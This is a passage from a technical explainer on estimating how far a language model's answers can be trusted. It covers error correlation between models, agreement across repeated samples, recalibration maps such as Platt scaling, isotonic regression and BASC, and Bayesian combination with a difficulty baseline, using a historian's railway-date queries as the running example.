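The chance that two models are both wrong is the product of their error rates plus a term that grows with the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, this chance is 0.5% if the errors are independent and can be as high as 5% if they aren't. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using a probe to read each model's verdict from its activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With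 a second type of probe, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Lowering the correlation had little effect because the product of the error rates doesn't depend on it. A more accurate second model can therefore help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without an answer key. They give two models a pair of claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In their example, both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs and also accept the true one in 6 of those, so the check finds 6 of the 10 shared errors. It misses the other 4, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. These confident errors matter most to the historian because they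 look exactly like agreement on the truth.

### Reasoning models

Many newer models are trained to reason at length before answering, but the gpt-4.1 models in Ding's study were not. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* isolates the effect of that reasoning using Qwen3 models from 2025, whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. It compares the two modes in an 8-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter model on five benchmarks, with eight answers per question.

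Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match. On GPQA, the chance that two wrong answers from the larger model matched rose from 0.61 to 0.74, and on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 0.30 to 0.49. The chance rose for all ten pairs of model and benchmark. Nine of these pairs had enough questions that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, and the chance still rose in all nine when only those questions were compared.

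But reasoning also made errors rarer. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. The overall effect on how well agreement separates right from wrong was small, as the AUROCs show:

| Model and questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH-500 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 8B, other four benchmarks | 0.87 | 0.81 |
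| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 32B, other four benchmarks | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Agreement therefore still ranks a reasoning model's answers well, though slightly less well than without reasoning. It did better without reasoning on only three of the five benchmarks.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two stronger models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on financial exam questions and calculations. They compared the answer to each original question with the answers to three altered versions, such as a translation or a version with reordered options or irrelevant extra text. This measures consistency across prompts, not agreement across repeated calls. They call a result consistent if its entropy-based score is at least 0.8.

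Their headline finding is that 60% of all the errors were consistent, and that in 78% of those cases every altered version got the same wrong answer. That sounds worse than it is, because about 90% of all results were consistent. The counts behind the headline give a more useful comparison:

| | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
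| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

An inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one, but accepting only the consistent answers reduced the error rate by just a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. A second model wouldn't have caught all the remaining errors. On a common set of 4,264 items, both models were consistently wrong on 159, when about 45 would be expected if their errors were independent. Some excess is inevitable, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for another.

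The contrast with gpt-4.1's 48% comes largely from accuracy. These models got 91% of their answers right, so selecting answers by a confidence signal unrelated to correctness would still have left an error rate of only 9%. The error rate among high-agreement answers is therefore of little use unless it is compared with the error rate among all answers.

Neither study sampled a leading commercial reasoning model repeatedly with an unchanged prompt. Ding's small Claude test did, and it counts as a test of reasoning models because those models reason internally even when the prompt asks for a direct answer. Opus 4.7 had a mean agreement of 0.94, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6. The test collected ten answers to each of 48 questions, which is a weak basis for comparing the two models. All the questions came from GPQA.

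### Several correct answers

Agreement can also be too low when a question has several correct answers. If the historian asks for the name of any station on the line, the model might give a different correct answer every time. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 answers, 6 are acetaminophen, 12 are ibuprofen and 2 are wrong. Although 90% of the answers are correct, acetaminophen has an agreement of only 0.3 and ibuprofen 0.6.

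To measure the effect, they built MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. The questions follow fixed templates, such as asking for one person who received a certain award between two years. Widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the kind of knowledge required. The results for Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, were:

| Correct answers per question | Accuracy | Average agreement |
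|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% |

Average agreement is close to accuracy when a question has one correct answer, but 26 points below accuracy when it has six. The drop in agreement from one answer to six was almost three times as large for the 70-billion-parameter model as for the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because the larger model has learned more of the correct answers and its samples vary among them.

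Mixing the four kinds of question lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.80 to 0.75. Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of all the sampled texts instead of counting how many match. A model that spreads its answers over a few likely names then scores higher than one that produces many unlikely ones. This raised the AUROC on the mixed questions slightly, to 0.77. The method requires token probabilities. Counts can't replace them, because the shares of all the answers always add up to 1.

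It is simpler for the historian to ask a question with only one correct answer, such as which station on the line opened first. If the sampled answers then disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. If such a question isn't possible and agreement is low, the historian should check whether the different answers contradict each other.

### When more samples stop helping

More calls reduce sampling error, but they don't expose a mistake the model makes consistently. If the model nearly always returns the same wrong date, the hundredth call will probably return it too.

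Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, measured how well agreement across samples predicts correctness, using Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions. With ten samples, agreement had a calibration error of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.79, and increasing the number to 100 barely improved either. Two questions chosen at random had the same agreement score 27% of the time with ten samples and 17% of the time with 100. Because a large group of answers shares the top score, a user who wants to accept slightly fewer answers may find no threshold that allows it.

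Their alternative, DINCo, adds a different kind of evidence. It asks the model to judge rival answers as well as its own:

1. Generate an answer and several alternatives to it.
2. In separate calls, ask how likely each one is to be correct.
3. Add up these confidences, giving less weight to alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the main answer.
4. Divide the main answer's confidence by the total, or by 1 if the total is smaller.
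5. Average the result with the main answer's agreement across samples.

Suppose the model, asked about each date separately, gives a confidence of 0.9 to 1867, 0.6 to 1876 and 0.3 to 1868. These add up to 1.8, but at most one of the dates can be right, so the model is less certain of 1867 than the 0.9 suggests. Dividing 0.9 by the total gives 0.5, and averaging that with an agreement of 0.6 gives 0.55.

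With five alternatives and five samples, DINCo had a calibration error of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.88 on the same trivia questions. Collecting 100 samples required 7.6 times as much computation and did worse. The advantage was smaller on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, and it partly depended on access to token probabilities:

| Model and method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
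| GPT-4.1, agreement | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1, DINCo | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1, DINCo from text alone | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreement | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, DINCo | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, DINCo from text alone | 0.08 | 0.70 |

Without token probabilities, DINCo was better calibrated than agreement but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For these two models, both from 2025, a historian who could see only the text would have done better using plain agreement to decide which dates to check.

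Answers to many questions agree after only a few samples, so sampling can often stop early. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the answers reach a consensus. It used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, and the most common answer was wrong just as often. When mini reasoned step by step, the rule saved 82% of the samples. It also saves samples when the model is confidently wrong, because the remaining samples would only have repeated the same wrong answer.

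## Converting agreement into a calibrated probability

If nine of ten sampled answers match, their agreement is 0.9. This can be read as a 90% chance of being correct only if 90% of answers with that much agreement are correct, which is usually not the case. In Ding's study of the gpt-4.1 models, raw agreement had a calibration error of 0.22 to 0.41 on GPQA.

Agreement can also be lower than accuracy. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the share of agents in a panel of language-model agents that gave the panel's most common answer. When the agents worked independently on GSM8K, this share was lower than the panel's accuracy, because the agents that were wrong often gave different wrong answers. When they answered in a chain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the share was higher than the panel's accuracy.

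A recalibration map corrects such errors. It is a function, fitted on questions with known answers, that turns a raw score into a probability.

### Logistic recalibration

Suppose the historian has already confirmed 200 railway dates in the archive. The historian asks the model for each date ten times, records how many of the ten answers match the most common one, and checks whether that answer is right. The table shows invented results for these questions, grouped into five bands of agreement. The columns on the right give the outputs of two recalibration maps.

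| Agreement | Questions | Correct | Share correct | Logistic map | Isotonic map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.475 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.475 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to the agreement s:

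P = σ(a + b·s)

As with success curves, we choose the values of a and b that make the recorded results most probable. The predicted number of correct answers then equals the actual number, 110. The two totals also match when we weight each answer by its agreement.

The fit gives a = −2.24 and b = 3.32. For an agreement of 0.9, a + b·s is 0.75, so the estimated probability that the answer is correct is σ(0.75) = 0.68. Each additional matching answer out of ten multiplies the odds of being correct by e^0.332, or about 1.4.

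This method assumes that the log-odds of being correct rise linearly with agreement. Labels from each band therefore contribute to the estimates for all the others, which helps when labels are scarce. But if the true relationship has a different shape, the curve will be wrong however many labels there are. In the table, the curve gives 0.60 for a band of 40 questions where 45% of the answers were correct. The gap is about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance or to the curve having the wrong shape.

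### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of being correct never falls as agreement rises. The usual procedure is short enough to do by hand:

1. List the share correct in each band, in order of agreement: 0.30, 0.50, 0.45, 0.65, 0.85.
2. Look for a share that is lower than the one before it. Here 0.45 follows 0.50.
3. Merge those two bands and use their combined share, 38/80 = 0.475.
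4. Repeat until no share is lower than the one before it. Here one merge is enough.

Of all sequences that never decrease, this one has the smallest squared error. An agreement of 0.9 becomes a probability of 0.65. The historian got 1867 in six of the first ten calls about the station, so the agreement is 0.6, which becomes a probability of 0.475, or 0.44 with the logistic map.

Real data can appear to violate even this weak assumption. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, collected 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models:

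| Agreement | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Share correct | Llama-3-8B: questions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

In Llama's top agreement band, ten of 35 answers were correct. Sampling error alone could easily produce the difference from the other two bands, though Bahuguna treats the low accuracy as an unexplained failure of agreement. Isotonic regression would give Llama's answers a probability of 0.30 or 0.32, which is reasonable for a model barely above chance. For Qwen, it would give 0.30 below an agreement of 0.75 and 0.53 above it.

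Logistic recalibration and isotonic regression work about equally well on real vote shares. For Huang and colleagues' panels, the calibration error averaged over five benchmarks was 0.180 with the raw share, 0.082 after logistic recalibration and 0.077 after isotonic regression. AUROC stayed at 0.73 after logistic recalibration, because a rising curve keeps the answers in the same order, but fell to 0.72 after isotonic regression, which creates ties by merging bands of vote shares.

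Those ties matter for choosing a threshold. In a test of confidences stated by small models, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that isotonic regression reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, while the logistic map kept them all. *CalArena* (2026), a large comparison of recalibration methods, found that smooth curves outperform binning methods on Brier score. Binning methods look better on ECE, which itself sorts answers into bins.

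### How many labels are enough

For bands chosen in advance, a standard inequality gives a cautious answer. With m labels in each of B bands, the measured share correct is within ε of the true share in every band at once, with probability at least 1 − α, if

ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2m) )

For five bands and α = 0.1, the historian's 40 labels per band guarantee only ε = 0.24. Reducing ε to 0.1 takes 231 labels per band, or 1,155 in all. Gupta and Ramdas prove in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) that nearly the same formula holds when you also use the labelled data to set the boundaries of equally filled bands. They suggest five bands for 1,000 labels and ten for 5,000.

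These figures are pessimistic because they must hold for any data. On real credit records, Gupta and Ramdas needed only 500 labels in ten bands to bring at least 90% of cases within 0.1 of the true rate, while their theory requires 1,500.

The logistic map needs fewer labels because it has only two parameters. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019), the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of bands when each band is estimated separately, but not when a curve is fitted. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026), which tested a text classifier, logistic recalibration needed about 20 labels for each type of question to come close to a simpler one-parameter correction, and isotonic regression needed about 80. Those are totals for a whole curve, and the raw scores were the classifier's own probabilities on synthetic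 questions, so they are only a rough guide for agreement. With 100 labels the logistic map is the safer choice, and with several hundred it makes sense to try isotonic regression too.

Measuring calibration across mixed question types can hide errors. Khan and Misri's classifier was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 0.05 on questions with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, so the overall calibration error was only 0.073. Applying one correction to every question raised the overall error to 0.173, because each type needed its own correction.

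### Why testing needs different questions

The historian's isotonic map has a calibration error of exactly zero on the 200 questions used to fit it, compared with 0.07 for the logistic map. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it, because each output is the share of correct answers in a group of those same questions. The error would be zero even if agreement were unrelated to correctness, so this comparison isn't evidence that isotonic regression is better.

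The historian should therefore set some questions aside for testing. If there are few labels, the historian can make better use of them by splitting the labelled questions into five parts, fitting the map on four, testing it on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been used for testing.

The test questions should also resemble the questions the historian will ask later. Khan and Misri's separate corrections had an average error of 0.073 with questions split at random, but 0.099 with whole datasets held out. *Pinocchio* (2026), which describes a confidence estimator for models available only through an interface, reports a larger drop in quality on unfamiliar subjects. Logistic recalibration with about 100 labels from the new subject cut the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050, but it didn't restore the estimator's lost ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

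### Calibrating without answer keys

If the historian has hundreds of questions but no confirmed dates, neither map can be fitted to correctness. Zollo and colleagues propose fitting one to agreement instead. Their method, Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), also avoids repeated calls once the map is ready:

1. **Collect pairs of answers.** For each question, draw one anchor answer and one probe, and record B = 1 if they match and B = 0 if they don't.
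2. **Score each anchor.** The simplest score is the average probability of its tokens. Alternatively, one can train a logistic regression to predict matches from the model's hidden state, meaning its activations at the last token of the anchor. This step may use more than one probe per question.
3. **Fit an isotonic map from score to B.** If step 2 involved training, this step needs separate questions.
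4. **Use the map.** For a new question, call the model once, compute the score and read off the confidence.

It may seem odd that one probe per question is enough. B equals the anchor's true share S only on average, so a single match or mismatch reveals very little about any one question. But if 100 anchors have nearly the same score and 70 of their probes match, the average agreement for answers with that score is about 0.70. In symbols, with U for the score,

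E[B | U] = E[ E[B | question, anchor] | U ] = E[S | U]

The map therefore estimates average agreement from yes/no observations, although nobody has measured the agreement for any single question.

### What the guarantee covers

Let C be the confidence that BASC reports and n the number of questions used for the isotonic map. Zollo and colleagues rely on a theorem from Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, which implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

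E| E[S | C] − C | ≤ K · n^(−1/6) · √(log(n/δ))

where K is a fixed constant. The left side is the calibration error for agreement, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. The theorem requires new questions to come from the same source as the old ones, and the score to be fixed before one fits the map. It doesn't require a good score. With a useless one, the map just gives nearly every answer the same confidence.

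The proof depends on how few distinct values the map can have. Each value is the share of ones in a group of 0/1 observations, and different groups must have different shares. Small groups allow only a few fractions, such as 0, 1/2 and 1, so many distinct values require large groups. For example, 200 observations can produce at most 31 distinct values. The maximum for n observations grows roughly as n^(2/3), more slowly than n, so as n increases the average group gets larger and its share more reliable.

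But the bound shrinks very slowly. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 64 times as many questions. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that it is too loose to be useful with the 200 to 400 questions in the experiments, so the practical reason to use BASC is its measured performance.

A more serious limit is that the theorem concerns agreement, while the historian wants to know about correctness. With Z for correctness (1 or 0),

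| E[Z | C] − C | ≤ | E[S | C] − C | + | E[Z − S | C] |

Among answers with the same confidence, the calibration error for correctness is at most the calibration error for agreement plus the gap between average agreement and accuracy. Unlabelled questions can reduce only the calibration error for agreement.

Suppose BASC gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.9. Further calls return the same answers 90% of the time, so the confidence predicts agreement exactly and the first term is zero. But only 600 of the answers are correct, so the second term is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3, and the error for correctness is also 0.3. A million more unlabelled questions would not change that error. Checking 100 of these answers in the archive would reveal it, because the share correct would probably fall between 0.5 and 0.7.

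### Nine reasoning models on five tasks

Zollo and colleagues tested BASC on nine open reasoning models from the Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All nine answered two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the multilingual PolyMath. Six also answered three sets of factual questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, which makes 36 combinations of model and task. For each combination, the researchers used 400 questions for fitting and 600 for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

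| Method | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| BASC with token probabilities | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC with a learned score, one probe | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| BASC with a learned score, four probes | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
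| Raw agreement, 100 calls per new question | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Learned score and map fitted to correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

All the BASC versions are much better calibrated than the three baselines at the top, which also use no labels. With token probabilities as the score, BASC has the lowest calibration error of any method without labels, but it separates right from wrong answers no better than the token probabilities do. The learned score improves AUROC a little. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, because replacing the hidden states with another model's embeddings of the question and response gave almost the same results.

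The Brier scores are less impressive than the calibration errors. Assigning every answer a probability equal to the model's overall accuracy on that task would have scored 0.170 on average, based on the accuracies Zollo and colleagues published, and BASC's best score is only slightly better at 0.159. Most of BASC's advantage over raw token probabilities therefore comes from getting the general level of confidence right, which could also be done with a small labelled set. Agreement over 100 calls scored 0.125, so repeated sampling is still much more informative when that many calls are practical.

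BASC was better calibrated on mathematics than on factual questions, where the models were much less accurate. The version with a learned score and one probe had a calibration error of 0.046 on mathematics and 0.119 on factual questions. Fitting to labels reduced these errors to 0.038 and 0.064, so labels helped most where agreement predicted correctness poorly.

On factual questions, BASC's 0.119 was lower than the 0.144 for raw agreement over 100 calls, even though BASC only predicts agreement. A likely reason is that its predictions are coarser. Answers with the same predicted agreement include some that the model repeats too often for their accuracy and some that it repeats too rarely, and these errors partly cancel.

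The separate isotonic step is essential. Training the score on all 400 questions and using it directly roughly doubled the calibration error. Isotonic regression did about as well as logistic recalibration on the learned score and significantly better on token probabilities.

### When the new questions are different

Zollo and colleagues also fitted BASC on one kind of question and tested it on another, so the guarantee no longer holds. They did this with groups of languages in PolyMath, with the two mathematics datasets and with the three factual datasets. The table shows the calibration errors.

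| Method | New languages | Other mathematics dataset | Other factual dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| BASC with token probabilities | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| BASC with a learned score, one probe | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Raw agreement, 100 calls per new question | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The learned score held up better than token probabilities as an input to BASC. But on mathematics its error doubled from 0.046 to 0.095, only slightly below the 0.101 for token probabilities without recalibration. Recalibrating token probabilities with BASC gave worse results than using them unchanged, apparently because the same token probability corresponds to different levels of agreement in the two datasets. Raw agreement avoids this problem because it needs no fitted map, but it takes 100 calls for every new question.

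## Combining the difficulty baseline with agreement

The historian next asks when the railway line closed, and nine of ten calls return 1964. Before the calls, the success curve had given a baseline probability of 0.70 at the question's estimated difficulty. A recalibration map fitted to agreement alone leaves out that 0.70, and the baseline alone leaves out the nine matching answers. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong:

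odds after = baseline odds × P(this agreement | correct) / P(this agreement | wrong)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It is how often correct answers show this much agreement, divided by how often wrong answers do. A ratio of 1 leaves the baseline unchanged.

### The same agreement at two difficulties

Suppose the historian has a labelled set of questions about as hard as this one. In that set, at least nine of ten samples agree on 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so the ratio is 60/20 = 3. A baseline of 0.70 means odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 7, or a probability of 7/8 = 0.875.

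A harder question, such as who designed the line's viaduct, might have a baseline of 0.30. On such questions, the model repeats its mistakes more often, and at least nine of ten samples agree for 50% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones.

| | Closing date | Viaduct designer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Baseline odds | 2.33 | 0.43 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 | 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25 |
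| Odds after | 7 | 0.54 |
| Probability after | 0.875 | 0.35 |

Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 questions like the viaduct one, the model answers 300 correctly, 150 of them with high agreement, and 700 incorrectly, 280 of them with high agreement. So 150 of the 430 high-agreement answers are correct, or 35%.

If the historian had also used the ratio of 3 for the viaduct, the result would have been 0.56. The name would then seem more likely right than wrong, when it actually has about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

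Low agreement, meaning fewer than nine matches, also has a likelihood ratio. On the easier questions, it occurs for 40% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, so it halves the odds that an answer is correct and gives a probability of 0.54. On the harder questions, it lowers the probability only from 0.30 to 0.26. Agreement therefore improves the estimates much more on the easier questions, where it lowers the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.18. The score for the harder ones stays at 0.21.

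The baseline and the ratio must refer to the same event. The shares above describe whether the modal answer of ten calls was correct, but a success curve fitted to single calls gives the probability that one call is correct. If single calls are correct on 70% of such questions and modal answers on 75%, the baseline should be 0.75, which gives a result of 0.90 instead of 0.875. The simplest fix is to fit the success curve to modal answers.

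*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) applies a Bayesian calculation to vote counts to decide when to stop sampling. It computes the probability that the leading answer is the one the model would give most often in the long run, not the probability that the answer is correct. The computed probability can reach 0.99 even for a date the model always gets wrong.

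### Likelihood ratios in real data

The likelihood ratio equals the odds of being correct among high-agreement answers divided by the odds among all answers, so one can calculate it without measuring the two shares separately. In Ding's GPQA results for gpt-4.1, 52% of answers with an agreement of at least 0.8 were correct, against 48% of all answers. The ratio is 1.08/0.92, or about 1.2. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, 72% of high-agreement answers and 58% of all answers were correct, a ratio of about 1.9. The ratios in Ding's other four GPQA comparisons fall between these two. The invented ratio of 3 is therefore high for questions of this kind.

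The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the share of wrong answers with high agreement. About 71% of gpt-4.1's wrong answers on GPQA had agreement of at least 0.8, so even if every correct answer had reached that level, the ratio would have been only 1.4.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which leading models gave the same answer in all five samples on 92 to 97% of 77 questions from the American law school admission test. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, when the models missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong option in all five samples. Unanimity then has a ratio close to 1, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the difficulty baseline.

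### Counting difficulty twice

A model's samples tend to agree more on easy questions, so agreement is partly evidence that the question is easy. The baseline already includes that evidence, and applying a ratio measured on a mixture of easy and hard questions counts it twice.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that agreement provides information only about difficulty. The model answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly. Its samples show high agreement on 80% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, whether or not its answer is correct.

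| | Easy | Hard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| with high agreement | 720 | 90 | 810 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| with high agreement | 80 | 210 | 290 |

The ratio is exactly 1 in each single-difficulty column, but in the last column it is (810/1,200) / (290/800) = 1.86. When agreement is high, applying 1.86 would raise the probability that an answer is correct from 0.30 to 0.44 on a hard question and from 0.90 to 0.94 on an easy one. Neither increase is justified, though the one on the easy question is less harmful.

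Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured this overlap on 1,000 competition mathematics problems from two benchmarks, HARP and E2H-AMC. They defined a problem's difficulty for one model as the share of seven other models that got it wrong. This excludes the model under study, whose own mistakes would otherwise make the problem look harder.

Their main measure of agreement compares the model's answers to seven rewordings of the problem that should all have the same answer, such as a translation into Chinese, a dialogue or a version with the conditions in a different order. The score is the share of the 21 pairs of answers that match, with missing answers never counting as a match. In one example, Qwen3-8B had answered the original wording correctly. Across the seven rewordings, it answered E twice and A three times, and two outputs contained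 no readable answer. The two Es make one matching pair and the three As make three, so the score is 4/21, or 0.19.

Disagreement under rewording had an average rank correlation with difficulty of 0.557 on E2H-AMC and 0.532 on HARP. Bao and colleagues also sampled seven answers to the unchanged question, which is closer to what the historian does. The entropy of those answers correlated with difficulty at about 0.51 on both benchmarks. On reading comprehension, logical deduction and general knowledge, the correlations for rewording were lower, between 0.24 and 0.48.

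The correlation persisted among problems the model answered correctly, at 0.550 on E2H-AMC and 0.423 on HARP, so it doesn't only reflect wrong answers being both less consistent and more common on hard problems. Among problems the model got wrong, the average correlation was only 0.179.

If correct answers agree much less as questions get harder, while wrong answers agree only slightly less, the likelihood ratio shrinks because its numerator falls faster than its denominator. The ratio was also smaller for the harder question in the two invented cases, although wrong answers there agreed more on that question. Some of the contrast between correct and wrong answers may be an artefact, because a model's mistakes fall mostly on hard problems, and a narrower range of difficulty lowers any correlation with difficulty.

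Ignoring difficulty can badly distort the denominator. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated votes for Ding's GPQA data. When they gave every question the model's average accuracy, a wrong answer won the vote on at most 0.6% of questions in three of four comparisons, and on 8.8% in the fourth. In the real data, wrong answers won on 42 to 60% of questions. Averaging obscures which questions the model nearly always gets wrong, so the researchers used each question's observed difficulty instead.

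### The same update as a regression

With enough labelled questions, one can estimate the whole update at once instead of sorting questions into groups. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a logistic regression can fit that sum:

log-odds of correct = a + b·η + c·s + d·η·s

Here η is the baseline's log-odds and s is the agreement. The coefficient c measures the effect of agreement among questions with the same baseline, so the regression counts difficulty only once. The last term, the interaction, allows agreement to matter more for easy questions than for hard ones.

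The two invented cases show how this works. Let D be 1 for the harder group and 0 for the easier one, and let H be 1 when at least nine of ten samples agree. With 1,000 questions in each group, the fit is

log-odds = 0.15 − 1.18·D + 1.79·H − 1.39·D·H

For the closing date, D = 0 and H = 1, so the log-odds are 1.95 and the probability is 0.875. For the viaduct, D and H are both 1, so the log-odds are −0.62 and the probability is 0.35. Refitting without the interaction forces agreement to have the same effect in both groups, and the probabilities become 0.81 and 0.42. Each is off by about 0.07, whereas using the wrong ratio made the viaduct's probability 0.21 too high.

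Estimating an interaction takes many labels. With 100 questions in each group instead of 1,000, the coefficient of −1.39 would have a standard error of 0.68, making it barely significant at the usual 5% level. The simple ratio of 3 would also be uncertain, because only six wrong answers would have high agreement. Its 95% confidence interval would run from 1.4 to 6.3, which corresponds to final probabilities from 0.77 to 0.94.

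The number of wrong answers usually limits the analysis more than the number of questions does. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) tested whether low agreement could trigger useful corrections. The model made only four errors that a correction could reach, but the statistical test needed six changed outcomes, so even a perfect method would have failed it. A historian whose model gets 95% of 200 labelled dates right has only ten errors, far too few to fit a regression with an interaction.

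A simpler version suits small labelled sets. One keeps the baseline's log-odds as they are and fits only two numbers:

log-odds of correct = η + a + c·s

This is the odds update with the same ratio at every difficulty. It still avoids double counting, because η stays in the equation while c is estimated. But it will overestimate the probability of a correct answer on hard questions if the true ratio shrinks with difficulty, as in the viaduct example. With only a few errors, even the estimate of c is mostly noise, and the better choice is the baseline or a one-input recalibration map, whichever does better on held-out questions.

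More data doesn't help much if the agreement scores hardly vary. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven models mark more than 20,000 student answers. They took five votes per mark, and all five agreed 89.5% of the time, although the marks were only about 75% accurate. They also fitted regressions with interactions between confidence and other features, and the interactions with features of the exam question were significant in only 12.4% of tests. Those features came from the text, so this is weak evidence about measured difficulty, but it suggests starting without an interaction between difficulty and agreement and adding one only if it improves held-out predictions.

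### Evidence that two inputs beat one

*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for combining difficulty with a second signal. The researchers showed models two patches of visual noise and asked which had the higher contrast. They set the difference in contrast, so they knew the exact difficulty of every trial. In other tasks, the models judged which of two circles was larger or whether a shape was more round or angular.

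The second signal was the gap between the raw scores, or logits, that the model gave to the two possible answers. A large gap means a strong preference for the chosen answer. The table shows the AUROC of each input, alone and combined.

| Model and task | Difficulty | Logit gap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, contrast | 0.864 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 3 12B, contrast | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.914 |
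| Gemma 3 12B, size | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3 12B, shape | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 4 12B, contrast | 0.952 | 0.958 | 0.970 |
| Gemma 4 12B, shape | 0.908 | 0.815 | 0.922 |

Using both inputs was best every time, though the gain over the better single input was only 0.01 to 0.04. The logit gap also predicted correctness among trials of similar difficulty. The same was true when Qwen compared the populations of two cities, a test of memory that is closer to the historian's questions. Qwen was right on only 62% of those comparisons.

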